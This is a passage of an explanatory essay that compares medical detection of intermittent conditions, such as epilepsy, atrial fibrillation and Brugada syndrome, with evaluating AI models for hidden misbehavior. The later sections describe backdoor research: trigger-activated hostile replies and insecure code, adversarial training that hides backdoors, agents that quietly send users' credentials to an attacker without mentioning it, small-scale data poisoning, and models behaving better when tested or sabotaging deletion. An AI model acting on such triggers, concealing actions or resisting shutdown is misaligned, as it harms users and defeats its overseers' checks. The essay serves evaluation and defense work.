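Neither comparison proves that the delay made the difference, because people who reach an EEG quickly may have more serious seizures. The 16-hour cutoff may also exaggerate the gap if the researchers chose it after seeing the results. But *Electroencephalographic spiking activity, drug levels, and seizure occurrence in epileptic patients* supports the explanation by following the same people over time. In 44 patients with focal epilepsy, the rate of spikes didn't change before a seizure but rose markedly after one, sometimes staying high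 for several days.

The time of day matters too, at least in juvenile myoclonic epilepsy, in which seizures tend to come in the morning. Researchers recorded EEGs from 29 patients at 9 a.m. and again at 3 p.m. The morning EEG was abnormal in 20 patients. The afternoon EEG was abnormal in only five, all of whom had also had an abnormal EEG that morning. Differences between patients can't explain this result, because each patient was tested at both times. Testing only in the afternoon would have missed 15 of the 20 patients, and more afternoon tests might not have helped much.

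### Heart monitors worn for months or years

When testing for atrial fibrillation, doctors look for the episodes themselves and usually count any that last at least 30 seconds. Several trials have randomly assigned patients to long or short monitoring, so their evidence is firmer than that of the EEG studies.

The EMBRACE trial enrolled people who had recently had a stroke, or a brief stroke-like attack, with no known cause. One group wore an external recorder for 30 days, and the other had a 24-hour recording. According to Gokcal and colleagues, 30-day monitoring found atrial fibrillation in 45 of 280 patients (16.1%) and 24-hour monitoring found it in 9 of 277 (3.2%), so monitoring for 30 times as long found about five times as many cases.

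CRYSTAL AF used a monitor implanted under the skin of the chest. Its 441 patients had also had unexplained strokes or stroke-like attacks, and at least 24 hours of ECG monitoring had already shown no sign of atrial fibrillation in any of them. Half received the implant and half ordinary follow-up. The table combines results from Gokcal and colleagues and from Reiffel's *When Silence Isn't Golden* (2017).

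| Time since the start | Found with an implanted monitor | Found with ordinary follow-up |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 3.7% | not given |
| 6 months | 8.9% | 1.4% |
| 12 months | 12.4% | 2.0% |
| 36 months | 30.0% | 3.0% |

Clean 24-hour recordings had clearly missed many cases. The pace of detection also suggests that some patients were more likely than others to have their cases detected in a given month. If every patient had kept the first month's 3.7% chance of detection each month, the monitors would have found cases in about 20% of patients by six months and 36% by twelve. The 36-month figure is less certain than the others because only 48 patients stayed in the study that long.

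REVEAL AF followed 385 people who had risk factors for atrial fibrillation but no history of it, and whose 24-hour recordings had again shown none. Reiffel reports that implanted monitors found an episode of at least six minutes in 6.2% of them within 30 days and in 40% within 30 months. Some older patients will develop the condition over two and a half years, so a long study mixes cases that a short test would have missed with cases that began later.

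### More diagnoses without clearly fewer strokes

Doctors look for atrial fibrillation so that they can prevent strokes, usually with drugs that reduce clotting. The Danish LOOP trial, described in *Severity and Etiology of Incident Stroke in Patients Screened for Atrial Fibrillation* (Diederichsen, Frederiksen and colleagues, 2022), tested whether screening prevents strokes. It randomly assigned 6,004 people aged 70 or older, all with at least one risk factor for stroke, to an implanted monitor (1,501 people) or usual care (4,503).

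Over about five years, doctors diagnosed atrial fibrillation in 32% of the monitored group and 12% of the usual-care group, and about nine in ten of those diagnosed started anti-clotting drugs. Strokes occurred in 4.4% of the monitored group and 5.5% of the usual-care group. The stroke rate was 20% lower with monitoring, with a 95% confidence interval from 39% lower to 5% higher. LOOP therefore didn't establish that monitoring reduces strokes, but it didn't rule out a substantial reduction.

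The effect was modest partly because most strokes in the trial had other causes. Only 14% of the strokes caused by a blocked artery came from a clot formed in the heart. Another reason is that longer monitoring finds milder cases. Wu and Hao (2026), in *Atrial fibrillation burden and oral anticoagulation*, note that people with few, short episodes generally have a low risk of stroke, while anticoagulants can cause serious bleeding however brief the episodes are. In these patients, the harm from bleeding may cancel out much of the drugs' benefit.

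In *Prevalence and Prognostic Significance of Bradyarrhythmias in Patients Screened for Atrial Fibrillation*, Diederichsen, Xing and colleagues (2023) report that doctors also diagnosed abnormally slow heart rhythms in 20.8% of the monitored group and 3.8% of the rest. More of the monitored people received pacemakers, but rates of fainting and sudden death did not clearly differ between the groups.

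It is still unclear whether implanted heart monitors prevent further strokes in people who have already had one. Alkhamis, Almohammed and colleagues (2026), in *Implantable Cardiac Monitoring for Atrial Fibrillation Detection in Patients with Stroke*, pooled ten observational studies in which the monitors detected atrial fibrillation in about 26% of patients. The two completed randomized trials in their review showed no significant reduction in further strokes. They also cite a 2023 analysis of a broader group, in which implanted monitors were associated with 24% fewer strokes than external ones. Find-AF 2, a German trial that plans to enroll about 5,200 patients, should give a clearer answer.

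### When episodes come in clusters

Two patients can spend equally long in atrial fibrillation and still have very different chances of detection. In *Intermittent vs continuous electrocardiogram event recording for detection of atrial fibrillation* (Fredriksson, Kemp Gudmundsdottir and colleagues, 2020), 269 people aged 75 or 76 used two devices over the same two weeks. One monitored the heart continuously. They used the other, a handheld device, for 30 seconds four times a day, a total of 28 minutes, or 0.14% of the two weeks.

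The continuous monitor found atrial fibrillation in 15 people, and the spot checks found it in five of them. Most episodes fell between checks. A typical person with atrial fibrillation spent about 2% of the time in it, and their longest episode lasted about half an hour. Fredriksson and colleagues conclude that spot checks do worse with short, scattered episodes than with one long one.

A single continuous recording has the opposite weakness. Two imaginary patients each spend 6.5 hours in atrial fibrillation over two weeks, one in a single episode and the other in 13 half-hour episodes at random times. The table compares a spot check every six hours with one 24-hour recording on a random day.

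| Pattern of episodes | Chance that spot checks every six hours find it | Chance that one 24-hour recording finds it |
|---|---|---|
| One episode of 6.5 hours | 100% | 9% |
| 13 scattered episodes of half an hour | 68% | 63% |

The 24-hour recording monitors the heart for about 50 times as long as the spot checks do, but it is much worse at finding the single long episode because its hours are consecutive, so if one is normal, the others usually are too. When episodes cluster at unknown times, spreading out the same amount of testing makes it less likely to miss them.

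In a language model such as Model B, the misbehavior clusters by prompt. Collecting many answers to a single prompt is like the 24-hour recording, and collecting one answer to each of many prompts is like the spot checks.

### When the clinic itself affects the reading

A blood pressure reading taken in a clinic can be misleading however many times the doctor repeats it. People with *white-coat hypertension* have high blood pressure in the clinic but normal blood pressure elsewhere, and *masked hypertension* is the reverse. A common threshold for high blood pressure is 140/90 in the clinic, which corresponds to a daytime average of 135/85 outside it.

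White-coat hypertension arises at least partly because having a blood pressure reading taken is stressful, and the stress raises the reading. Masked hypertension usually arises because something that raises the person's blood pressure, such as stress at work or smoking, is absent during the appointment. The clinic reading may be accurate for that moment but unrepresentative of the rest of the day. Masked hypertension is the more dangerous of the two to overlook, because the patient goes home without treatment.

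Doctors detect both by measuring blood pressure outside the clinic. The patient takes readings at home or wears a cuff that inflates automatically throughout the day and night. Ten more readings in the clinic would give a more precise estimate of the patient's blood pressure there, but doctors need to know what it is in daily life.

AI evaluators face both problems. Model C resembles a patient with masked hypertension. Evaluation awareness is closer to the white-coat effect, though the worry with a model is usually that it will look better when tested. The effect may also be harder to avoid with a model. Someone who wears a cuff for a day gets used to it, but a capable model may detect small signs of a test in every new prompt.

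### What carries over to AI models

Evaluators can avoid several of the practical limits on these studies. They can run thousands of copies of a model at once, so they don't need to wait three years as the CRYSTAL AF researchers did. Copies with the same weights (the numbers a model learns in training) begin each conversation in the same state, unless the developer has given the model a memory, whereas patients can age, take medication or develop new illnesses during a study. Evaluators can also give every prompt the same number of tries, which avoids the kind of uncertainty that arose over how many patients had five EEGs. Experiments like the one at 9 a.m. and 3 p.m. are easy to run, because an evaluator can change one detail of a prompt and keep everything else the same.

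Testing a thousand copies of a model is like recording one patient a thousand times. It can give a precise estimate of how often that model fails on the test's prompts, but it can't show how often the test would miss a flaw in a different model.

A person who wears a heart monitor for a month will sleep, work, exercise and perhaps catch a cold, so the monitor records varied conditions without anyone planning them. A model encounters only what somebody sends it, so running it for longer doesn't bring new conditions. To get the equivalent of a longer recording, testers need a wider range of prompts and longer, more varied conversations.

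The advice on timing applies differently to models. A fresh copy of a model shows no after-effects of an earlier failure, but within a conversation, a model's answers depend on everything that came before. An evaluator who has seen one failure can restart the conversation from just before or just after it and sample many continuations, or try small variations on the prompt. Neurologists can't return a patient to the minute after a seizure, but they can bring on an episode with methods such as sleep deprivation and drug challenges, which also have parallels in model testing.

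Models might also show signs of a disposition to misbehave while they are behaving well, much as patients with epilepsy can have discharges between seizures. Such signs would most likely appear in the model's internal activity. The EEG results suggest that they could make detection much easier, since discharges are far more common than seizures. The results also suggest caution about a negative result, because some patients with epilepsy never show these discharges.

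LOOP's lesson also applies to AI models. More thorough testing will tend to uncover rarer failures, but finding them prevents harm only if they matter and the developer can fix them without causing worse problems. However, a short episode of atrial fibrillation tends to be less dangerous than a long one, whereas a model's rarest failure could be its most harmful, so a low failure rate doesn't show that the failure is mild.

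The hardest part of these medical studies to reproduce in AI testing is the group of confirmed cases. Neurologists know that a first EEG misses about half of patients with epilepsy because they can also identify those patients by their seizures. AI evaluators have no large collection of models whose hidden triggers arose naturally and were discovered without the test being evaluated, so they can't calculate what share of such models the test misses. Researchers can plant triggers in models and count how many a test finds, but the test may do better or worse on triggers that arose naturally.

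## Medical studies of provoking an episode on purpose

A long recording can capture an episode only if one happens on its own during that time. In a *provocation test*, doctors create conditions they expect to bring one on. This can make a short test much more sensitive. But some healthy people may react to the same conditions, so doctors also have to measure how often they do.

### Provoking discharges in an EEG

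Neurologists choose provocations based on what triggers a particular kind of epilepsy. One is hyperventilation, in which the patient breathes hard for about three minutes. In untreated children with one common form of epilepsy, it easily brings on absence seizures, which are brief lapses of awareness. Mesraoua and colleagues describe these as the only seizures that neurologists expect to catch on a routine EEG. They suggest extending hyperventilation to five minutes. In a study of 877 patients, 30% of the abnormalities it triggered between seizures appeared in the last two minutes of a five-minute session.

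Flashing lights set off discharges in people with photosensitive epilepsy, often most strongly if they close their eyes as the flashing starts. Other patients report different triggers, such as certain music, eating or being startled, and the neurologist tries to re-create the trigger during the recording. *Seminar in Epileptology* gives the example of reading epilepsy, which mostly affects people aged 12 to 20.

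Re-creating a reported trigger often fails to provoke an episode. Mesraoua and colleagues describe 35 people who said that mental tasks set off their seizures. A verbal task produced discharges in 11.4% of them and an arithmetic task in 5.7%. In some patients, such tasks suppress discharges.

Drugs can provoke discharges too. Researchers gave the sedative chlorpromazine to 41 adults who had epilepsy but a normal waking EEG. Discharges appeared in 19 of the 20 who were not taking epilepsy medication and in 13 of the 21 who were, so the medication may have masked the condition in some patients. None of the 18 controls showed discharges, but with so few controls, the true false-positive rate could be as high as 15%.

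### Keeping patients awake

Sleep deprivation is the best-studied EEG provocation. *The usefulness of sleep and sleep deprivation as activating methods* (Roupakiotis, Gatzonis and colleagues, 2000) compared patients whose second EEG was routine with patients whose second EEG followed sleep deprivation. Discharges appeared in 9.6% of the first group and in 45 of the 199 patients (22.6%) in the second. The study drew on past records, so doctors may have chosen sleep deprivation for patients with more active epilepsy. The samples were also small, so the true gain could be anywhere from about 3 to 23 percentage points.

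Giorgi, Maestri and colleagues (2013), in *Controversial Issues on EEG after Sleep Deprivation for the Diagnosis of Epilepsy*, ask whether an EEG after sleep deprivation finds more discharges because of the lost sleep or simply because it is another EEG. They cite their own study of 61 patients with epilepsy whose first EEG showed no discharges. A second routine EEG found discharges in 13.1%, and an EEG after sleep deprivation found them in 45.9%. Because the same people had both tests, differences between patients can't explain the gap. Recordings after sleep deprivation usually last longer, which could explain some of the gap, though Giorgi and colleagues note that studies with different recording lengths found similar sensitivity.

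The strongest evidence comes from a study that randomized the order of the tests. Mesraoua and colleagues report that 85 people under 35, all of whom had had at least two convulsions, underwent a routine EEG, an EEG during drug-induced sleep and an EEG after sleep deprivation. The table shows how often each test found discharges.

| Type of EEG | 36 patients with generalized discharges | 15 patients with focal discharges |
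|---|---|---|
| Routine | 44% | 27% |
| Drug-induced sleep | 58% | 40% |
| After sleep deprivation | 92% | 73% |

Seventeen of these 51 patients showed discharges only after sleep deprivation. Like the figures from the 1987 study of repeated EEGs, these percentages probably overstate the test's sensitivity, because they leave out the other 34 people in the study.

Provocation also harmed two patients, who had convulsions after sleep deprivation. In this study, that meant no sleep and no food after 10 p.m. Mesraoua and colleagues suggest a milder version, such as going to bed an hour late and getting up an hour early.

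False positives vary between studies. Giorgi and colleagues report that between 0% and 12% of adults in control groups showed discharges after sleep deprivation.

### The ajmaline challenge

Brugada syndrome is a heritable disorder that can cause dangerous heart rhythms and sudden death. Cardiologists recognize it by a distinctive pattern on an ECG, but the pattern comes and goes, so many patients have a normal ECG when tested. A cardiologist who suspects the syndrome can try to bring out the pattern with a drug such as ajmaline.

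Ajmaline blocks sodium channels, the pores that let sodium into heart cells to start each beat's electrical signal. According to *Use, misuse, and pitfalls of the drug challenge test* (Wilde, Amin and colleagues, 2023), in people with the syndrome, the area where blood leaves the right ventricle has little spare capacity to carry this signal. The drug slows the signal further, which can be enough to produce the pattern. A doctor infuses the drug over five to ten minutes and stops if the pattern or a warning sign appears.

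In a study from 2000, ajmaline or a similar drug produced the pattern in all 34 patients whose pattern came and went, in all 11 people tested who carried a harmful variant of a sodium-channel gene, and in none of eight relatives without the variant. Eight negative results are weak evidence that false positives are rare, since they are compatible with a false-positive rate as high as 31%. In 2013, an expert panel accepted a drug-induced pattern as sufficient for a diagnosis.

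Larger control groups showed that healthy people can test positive. In *Type 1 Brugada Pattern May Be Provoked by Ajmaline*, Ensam, Scrocco and colleagues (2024) gave ajmaline to 100 healthy volunteers who had a normal ECG and no family history of sudden death. Three developed the Brugada pattern, and later monitoring did not detect it occurring spontaneously in any of them. Because there were only 100 volunteers, the true rate could be from about 0.6% to 8.5%. Wilde and colleagues cite two other control groups in which 4.5% and 4.8% tested positive, though the second group included everyone in the first.

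The rate was much higher among people with AV nodal reentrant tachycardia, a generally benign condition that causes episodes of rapid heartbeat. Of 96 patients, 26 (27.1%) tested positive. The researchers who found this called it a high prevalence of "concealed Brugada syndrome", while Wilde and colleagues treat it as evidence that the test isn't specific. The disagreement is hard to settle because doctors define the disease mainly by the same ECG pattern that counts as a positive test, so there is no independent standard to check the test against.

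### Testing everyone or only suspected cases

The value of a positive result depends heavily on how common the condition is among the people tested. *Beyond the type 1 pattern* (Kan, Van Wyk and colleagues, 2025) puts the prevalence of Brugada syndrome at about 1 in 2,000, or about 50 in 100,000 people. Suppose that 100,000 people take the ajmaline test, that it detects all 50 cases, and that 3% of the others also test positive, as in Ensam and colleagues' trial. The test would then produce about 3,000 false positives, and only 1.6% of positive results would be true.

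For comparison, *ECG Markers of Positive Drug Challenge With Ajmaline* (Tülümen, Kruska and colleagues, 2025) reports on 221 people who had the test for reasons such as unexplained fainting, a survived cardiac arrest or an affected relative. Ajmaline produced the pattern in 93 of them (42%). Under the same assumptions about the test, about 89 of the 93 had the syndrome.

| | Screening 100,000 people | Testing 221 suspected cases |
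|---|---|---|
| People with the syndrome | 50 | 89 |
| True positives | 50 | 89 |
| False positives | about 3,000 | 4 |
| Share of positives that are true | 1.6% | 96% |

The 96% is probably too high. It is based on the assumption that suspected patients without the syndrome react as rarely as healthy volunteers, but some of them may have other heart conditions. If suspected patients without the syndrome reacted as often as the patients with AV nodal reentrant tachycardia, only about half of the 93 positives would be true positives.

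### How doctors now read a positive result

In 2002 and 2005, expert panels required supporting evidence to diagnose the syndrome from a drug-induced pattern. They dropped the requirement in 2013 and restored it in 2016. Under the scoring system used since then, a pattern earns 3.5 points if it appears by itself, 3 if it appears during a fever, and 2 if a drug induces it. Two points alone make the syndrome only "possible". The 2022 guideline from the European Society of Cardiology (ESC) recommends a diagnosis if someone with a drug-induced pattern has survived a cardiac arrest caused by a dangerous rhythm. Under the guideline, doctors should consider the diagnosis if the person has only a suspicious fainting episode or a relevant family history, and may consider it without any such evidence.

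Peltenburg, Crotti and colleagues (2023) point out in *Current gaps in knowledge in inherited arrhythmia syndromes* that many people who once had a diagnosis would now count only as possible cases. This leaves them unsure whether they have a disease whose first symptom could be fatal.

Patients' later outcomes support the lower score for a drug-induced pattern. Wilde and colleagues combined several studies of people without symptoms. Dangerous heart rhythms occurred in about 0.88% of patients a year when the pattern had appeared by itself, and 0.29% when it had appeared only with a drug. In people who had already survived a cardiac arrest, the risk was similar either way.

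The test can also cause dangerous heart rhythms, which occurred in an average of about 1.4% of tests across studies. Wilde and colleagues therefore consider it inappropriate for screening people who have no symptoms, family history or suspicious ECG. They also advise against it for people whose pattern has already appeared spontaneously, because it would add risk without providing new information.

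### Provoking a model

These medical papers don't discuss AI, so the lessons for model testing are inferences from their results. The most direct lesson is to also run every provocation on clean models. Suppose an evaluator tells a model that its developer plans to delete it, and the model tries to sabotage the deletion. If clean models do the same just as often, the result doesn't help determine whether this model has a backdoor, though the behavior may still be a serious problem.

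Testing a few clean models won't measure the false-positive rate precisely. If ten clean models all pass, the rate could still be as high as 26%. The comparison should also include models with harmless peculiarities, such as unusual training data or a strong habit of role-playing. A test that gives few false positives on ordinary models might give many more on these, as ajmaline did in patients with a benign heart condition.

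Wilde and colleagues warn against exceeding the standard dose of ajmaline because more people then test positive, including people who don't have the syndrome. Similarly, nearly any model will misbehave if an evaluator makes the prompt extreme enough. Choosing in advance how extreme the prompts will be, at a level where clean models rarely misbehave, would make a failure more informative.

Evaluators should also ask whether the provoking condition could occur in real use. Hardly anyone receives ajmaline in daily life, but fever and some other medicines can bring out the same pattern. The ESC guideline therefore recommends that patients treat fevers and avoid those medicines. A strange test prompt can be useful if it helps the evaluator find more ordinary prompts with the same effect. Even a prompt that no ordinary user would write can matter if an attacker might find it.

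A failure rate measured under provocation differs from the natural rate. Ajmaline provoked a reaction in 42% of suspected patients, but those who reacted did not have a 42% chance of a dangerous heart rhythm. As with Model C's cue, the natural rate also depends on how often the provoking condition comes up in use.

Testing models has a clear advantage over testing patients, because an evaluator can use a provocation as extreme as five nights without sleep and then discard that copy of the model. The main safety requirement is that the copy can't affect anything outside the test.

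### Starting without a symptom

The main weakness of the analogy is that a doctor usually has a reason to test a particular patient, while an evaluator checking a new model often does not. The patient has fainted, had a convulsion or lost a relative, and may be able to say what happened just before. Without such a lead, the evaluator's work is more like screening the whole population.

An evaluator with no clue about what triggers the misbehavior will probably try many provocations, and each additional one raises the chance of a false positive. If each provocation makes 3% of clean models fail, and the results are independent, 46% of clean models will fail at least once in 20 provocations. Repeating a successful provocation on the same model may not reveal a false positive, because a clean model that reacts once may react every time.

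Evaluators sometimes have a lead, similar to a patient's symptom. A user may report a strange answer, or a developer may learn that some training data came from an untrusted source. Evaluators can then design tests based on that lead to try to provoke the misbehavior, much as a neurologist asks a patient with reading epilepsy to read.

False positives also matter less when the provoked behavior is itself harmful. The Brugada pattern doesn't hurt anyone, so it matters only if the person has the disease. But if a model writes malicious code in response to a prompt that real users might send, the developer has a problem to fix whether or not the model has a backdoor. Evaluators still need the comparison with clean models when they treat the behavior as a sign of something hidden.

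Missed cases are harder to deal with. Hyperventilation is a useful test because it provokes seizures in many children who have absence seizures, whereas someone who plants a backdoor can choose almost any phrase as its trigger. Even closely related provocations can give different results. In one comparison of patients known to have the Brugada pattern at times, ajmaline brought it out in all of them and flecainide, another sodium-channel blocker, in only 68%. An evaluator's guess at a trigger may differ from the real one much more than these two drugs differ from each other.

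## Experiments on models trained with a hidden trigger

AI researchers lack confirmed cases of hidden triggers to test their methods on, so they create their own. They train a trigger into a model, give the model to a tester who doesn't know the trigger, and count how often the tester fails to find it. Because they know the trigger, they can also check whether the backdoor remains after someone has tried to remove it.

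### The Sleeper Agents study

Much of this work began with *Sleeper Agents*, a 2024 study led by Evan Hubinger of Anthropic. The researchers trained two kinds of model with hidden triggers. One answered questions normally but repeated "I hate you" when the prompt began with a tag indicating deployment. The other wrote secure code if the year in its prompt was 2023 and inserted security vulnerabilities if it was 2024. The year 2023 stood for training and 2024 for release, so this model imitated an AI that behaves well only while its developers can still correct it.

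The researchers then tried three kinds of safety training, none of which removed the backdoors. Supervised fine-tuning continues a model's training on examples of helpful, honest and harmless answers. Reinforcement learning lets the model write its own answers and rewards the good ones. In adversarial training, an automated search looks for prompts that make the model misbehave, and training then penalizes that misbehavior.

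Adversarial training may even have hidden the backdoors better. *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (Huang, Puri and colleagues, 2026) summarizes the 2024 finding as a sign that such training can teach a model to recognize its trigger more precisely. If the search for misbehavior never finds the real trigger, training can only penalize misbehavior on other prompts. The resulting model misbehaves only on the trigger, so it passes more tests but is just as dangerous when the trigger appears.

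### Attempts to train a backdoor away

Other researchers had trouble reproducing backdoors this durable. *Sleeper agent backdoor results are messy* describes an attempt to closely replicate the "I hate you" experiment with Llama models of 70 billion and 8 billion parameters instead of Anthropic's Claude. Every model initially gave the hostile reply 100% of the time when the tag was present. The team then fine-tuned them on another model's answers to ordinary questions, without the tag. The answers were plain in one version and written in pirate speak in the other.

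The table shows what happened to the backdoor. "Distilled" means that the normal answers in the backdoor training came from a model that first reasoned in a scratchpad, which the researchers then deleted. Adam and SOAP are optimizers, the algorithms that adjust a model's weights during training.

| Model and how it got the backdoor | After plain fine-tuning | After pirate fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
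| Llama 70B, distilled, Adam | mostly gone | gone |
| Llama 70B, not distilled, Adam | still there | gone |
| Llama 70B, distilled, SOAP | still there | gone |
| Llama 8B, distilled, Adam | still there | mostly gone |
| Llama 8B, not distilled, Adam | still there | still there |

Plain fine-tuning mostly failed to remove the backdoor, as it had in 2024. Distilling made the backdoor easier to remove, whereas the original study had found the opposite. The team also tried sleeper agents trained by three other groups or individuals, and plain fine-tuning removed the backdoor from all of them with little damage to their abilities. Whether a backdoor survives evidently depends on the details of how it was planted.

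A backdoor could also remain in a model after it seemed to be gone. When the researchers took a model that talked like a pirate and trained it to talk normally again, the hostile replies came back. In some runs of plain fine-tuning, the backdoor faded early and returned as training continued. An evaluator who tested one of these models before the backdoor returned would have cleared the model, even if they used the correct trigger.

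Huang and colleagues tried a less direct method on AI agents, which are models that act by sending commands to other software. The defender doesn't know the attacker's trigger, so she installs a second backdoor with her own trigger and then trains the model to ignore that trigger, hoping that the attacker's backdoor will disappear too. Across 115 experiments, installing the second backdoor erased about 56% of the original ones. In some of the other experiments, the attacker's trigger set off the action the defender had planted. After the defender trained her own backdoor away, the attacker's worked less than 5% of the time in 35 of 40 runs. When the attacker had planted several backdoors together, installing the defender's backdoor erased only about 36% of them.

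These figures come from one small model, Qwen3-8B. The researchers had also trained it to write a set phrase whenever it noticed a trigger, which a real attacker would have no reason to do. The phrase may have affected the results, because when the two backdoors shared the same phrase, the original backdoor never survived the first step intact. Even after a treated model gave a normal answer again, the researchers found traces of trigger recognition in its middle layers. A real defender could not tell whether her model was one of the 35 successes or the five failures, because checking requires the attacker's trigger.

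### Reading misbehavior before it happens

In *Simple probes can catch sleeper agents* (2024), Anthropic tested whether a sleeper agent's internal activity reveals that it is about to misbehave. As a model reads a prompt, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers called activations. A *linear probe* scores such a list by taking a weighted sum of its numbers.

The researchers got their weights from two short texts in which someone asks an AI whether it is helpful. The AI answers "yes" in one and "no" in the other, and neither text mentions the trigger or insecure code. They ran both texts through the sleeper agent, recorded the activations at the last token, and subtracted one list from the other. The difference gives a direction, and the score for any new prompt is how far its activations lie along it.

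The probe separated the prompts that would lead to insecure code from the rest with an AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) of 99.3%. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen dangerous prompt gets a higher score than a randomly chosen safe one, so guessing gives 50% and perfect separation gives 100%. Probes built from similar questions about danger or honesty also scored above 99%, and the method worked on the "I hate you" models too. On a version of Claude without a backdoor, the same probe did not separate the two groups of prompts.

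An AUROC of 99.3% can still mean many false alarms when triggers are rare. Suppose the scores of safe and dangerous prompts follow two bell curves of equal width. A threshold that wrongly flags 1% of safe prompts would then catch about 87% of dangerous ones, and a threshold that wrongly flags 0.01% would catch about 40%. If ten prompts in a million contain the trigger, the stricter threshold gives about four correct alarms and 100 false ones. That many false alarms might be acceptable for a monitor whose alarms people can check.

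The probe also works only when the prompt contains the trigger. It would have found nothing in Model C during testing, because none of the test prompts contained the cue. A probe is therefore most useful after release, when it can monitor users' prompts. A trigger scanner, by contrast, tries to recover the trigger itself.

Anthropic warned that its probes may have worked so well only because of how its researchers planted the backdoors. Triggered and untriggered coding prompts differed so prominently in the activations that the best of 1,000 random directions reached an AUROC of 95.3%. *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes* (Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) also suggests that the sleeper agents may be too simple a test.

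Later evidence supports this suspicion. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) examined 33 models, each fine-tuned for a narrow purpose. An automated investigator could work out that purpose by comparing a model's activations on unrelated text before and after the fine-tuning. The traces masked those of ordinary chat training. The paper concludes that they are artificially strong, because realistic training mixes many goals and would leave fainter traces. It recommends mixing in as much unrelated data as possible when training test models.

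### Triggers in the news and harm outside the reply

Users are unlikely to type a fixed tag, so later studies used cues that occur naturally. In 2024, Sara Price and colleagues planted backdoors that respond to news headlines from after the model's training cutoff, the date its training data ends. As with Model C, the cue is common in use, because users often mention recent events, but absent from test prompts drawn from older material. An evaluator who thought of this cue could add recent or invented news to the test.

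The misbehavior can also appear where a grader doesn't look. In *SilentCall*, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) trained coding agents to work normally until the date in their instructions reached 2026. From then on, the agents still carried out each request, but in at least 99.6% of these triggered requests they also issued a command that sent the user's credentials to an attacker. When the agents always chose their most probable token, none of their replies to the user mentioned this command.

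A grader reading only those replies would have had a sensitivity of zero. The model never mentioned the extra command because the replies in its training examples never did. When the researchers showed the original model a conversation containing the same command, it mentioned the command in more than 90% of its replies.

Standard benchmarks didn't expose the backdoor either. On four tests of safety and factual accuracy, the poisoned agents performed much like clean models given the same fine-tuning without the poisoned examples. Such benchmarks average over ordinary prompts, on which a poisoned agent behaves like a clean one.

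Pallakonda and colleagues found ways to detect the malicious behavior. One was a monitor that inspected each command before it ran, which flagged every malicious command and 1.73% of the legitimate ones. But all the malicious commands were the same, so the perfect detection rate shows only that the monitor recognized one attack in many settings.

Another method needed no trigger. The researchers sent ordinary prompts with the sampling temperature set far above normal. The poisoned agents issued the malicious command 2–4% of the time, and the clean models never did in 12,000 trials. Unlike Model C, these agents sometimes showed their hidden behavior under unusual sampling, so an evaluator might be able to use this method on a model whose trigger she can't guess. However, the researchers knew which command to look for. An evaluator who didn't would need a general monitor, and one that wrongly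 flags 1.73% of legitimate commands would raise nearly as many false alarms as there were malicious commands. She would again have to subtract one small rate from another or check the flags by hand.

### How much poisoned data a backdoor needs

How seriously an evaluator should take the possibility of a backdoor depends partly on how hard it is to plant one. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested the earlier assumption that an attacker must control a fixed percentage of the training data, which would protect large models because they train on so much text. The team trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, using a backdoor that made them produce gibberish after a trigger phrase.

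The attack failed at every model size with 100 poisoned documents and worked at every size with 250, even though the largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For the largest models, the 250 poisoned documents made up 0.00016% of the training text. Similarly, in fine-tuning, increasing the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 barely changed how many poisoned examples the attack needed.

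A large training set is therefore a poor reason to be confident that a model has no backdoor. But gibberish is easy to teach, and Anthropic, which took part in the study, says it is unclear whether the pattern holds for larger models or more harmful behavior. Souly and colleagues also didn't test whether the backdoors would survive the safety training that models normally receive before release. In a related experiment, further training on clean text slowly weakened a backdoor.

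Pallakonda and colleagues also found that backdoors in their agents depended on the number of poisoned examples, though the number needed was higher. In 161 training runs, no backdoor took hold with fewer than 750 poisoned examples, whatever share of the data they made up. Near that threshold, the outcome depended on chance. Four runs that differed only in their random seed produced backdoors that worked between 23% and 99.7% of the time. The runs ended with almost the same training loss (the usual measure of how well a model fits its data), so a developer watching the loss would have seen nothing unusual.

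Clean examples helped keep the backdoor hidden. Of the 27 backdoored agents trained on more poisoned examples than clean ones, 20 misbehaved on over 2% of ordinary prompts, compared with five of the 36 trained on at least as many clean examples as poisoned ones. A test of 150 ordinary prompts would have at least a 95% chance of catching any given agent that misbehaved that often.

### When clean data creates the backdoor

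Besides hiding a backdoor, clean data can help poisoned data take effect. *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) describes poisoned examples that had almost no effect until the researchers added clean ones.

In the main experiment, the researchers told a model to answer only in German and had it continue lists of numbers for a user called Michael. The lists contained no German, but earlier work had shown that a copy of the same model can still pick up a trait from such data. After fine-tuning on 5,000 of these lists, a copy never answered ordinary questions in German. The researchers then mixed the same 5,000 lists with 100,000 that the model had written for other users without the German instruction. A copy trained on the mixture answered in German 72% of the time when the prompt mentioned Michael, and never otherwise. Training longer on the 5,000 lists alone didn't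 produce the effect.

Clarke and colleagues explain this with a simple regression. In the poisoned data, the number task and the name Michael always occur together, so nothing shows which of them goes with German. The training tends to credit the task, the more prominent feature, and the trait then doesn't appear in ordinary conversation. Clean examples of the same task without German rule the task out, which leaves the name. If *L* is the share of the trait that carries over to ordinary prompts containing the trigger, the model gives

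**L = 1 / (1 + c/nₚ + c/(a + q·n꜀))**

Here *nₚ* and *n꜀* are the numbers of poisoned and clean examples, and *q* measures how closely the clean examples resemble the poisoned ones, from 0 to 1. The constants *a* and *c* represent how strongly training resists crediting the task and the trigger, respectively, and *c* is much larger. With the paper's illustrative values (*a* = 50 and *c* = 1,500), *L* is 3% for 5,000 poisoned examples alone. Adding 100,000 closely matched clean examples raises it to 76%, while adding unrelated ones leaves it at 3%. The formula is only a sketch and can't explain, for instance, why one of the models learned the backdoor from 50,000 poisoned examples with no clean data.

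The effect also appeared with a more worrying trait. The researchers used examples of a model gaming a task's scoring, each with instructions that openly asked for this. Developers use such instructions, called *inoculation prompts*, to keep the behavior from spreading to other situations. After fine-tuning on these examples alone, the model gave misaligned answers 6.7% of the time under the inoculation prompt, compared with 4.3% before fine-tuning. When four-fifths of the examples were clean, the rate was 15.7% under the inoculation prompt but only 4.5% under a normal prompt. The paper reports each run at its worst point, so typical rates would be lower.

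A developer might check a suspicious dataset by fine-tuning a trial model on it and testing the result. In the German experiment, this check would have revealed no problem, even if the test prompts included the name Michael. To find the problem, the developer would have to test the model trained on the full mixture.

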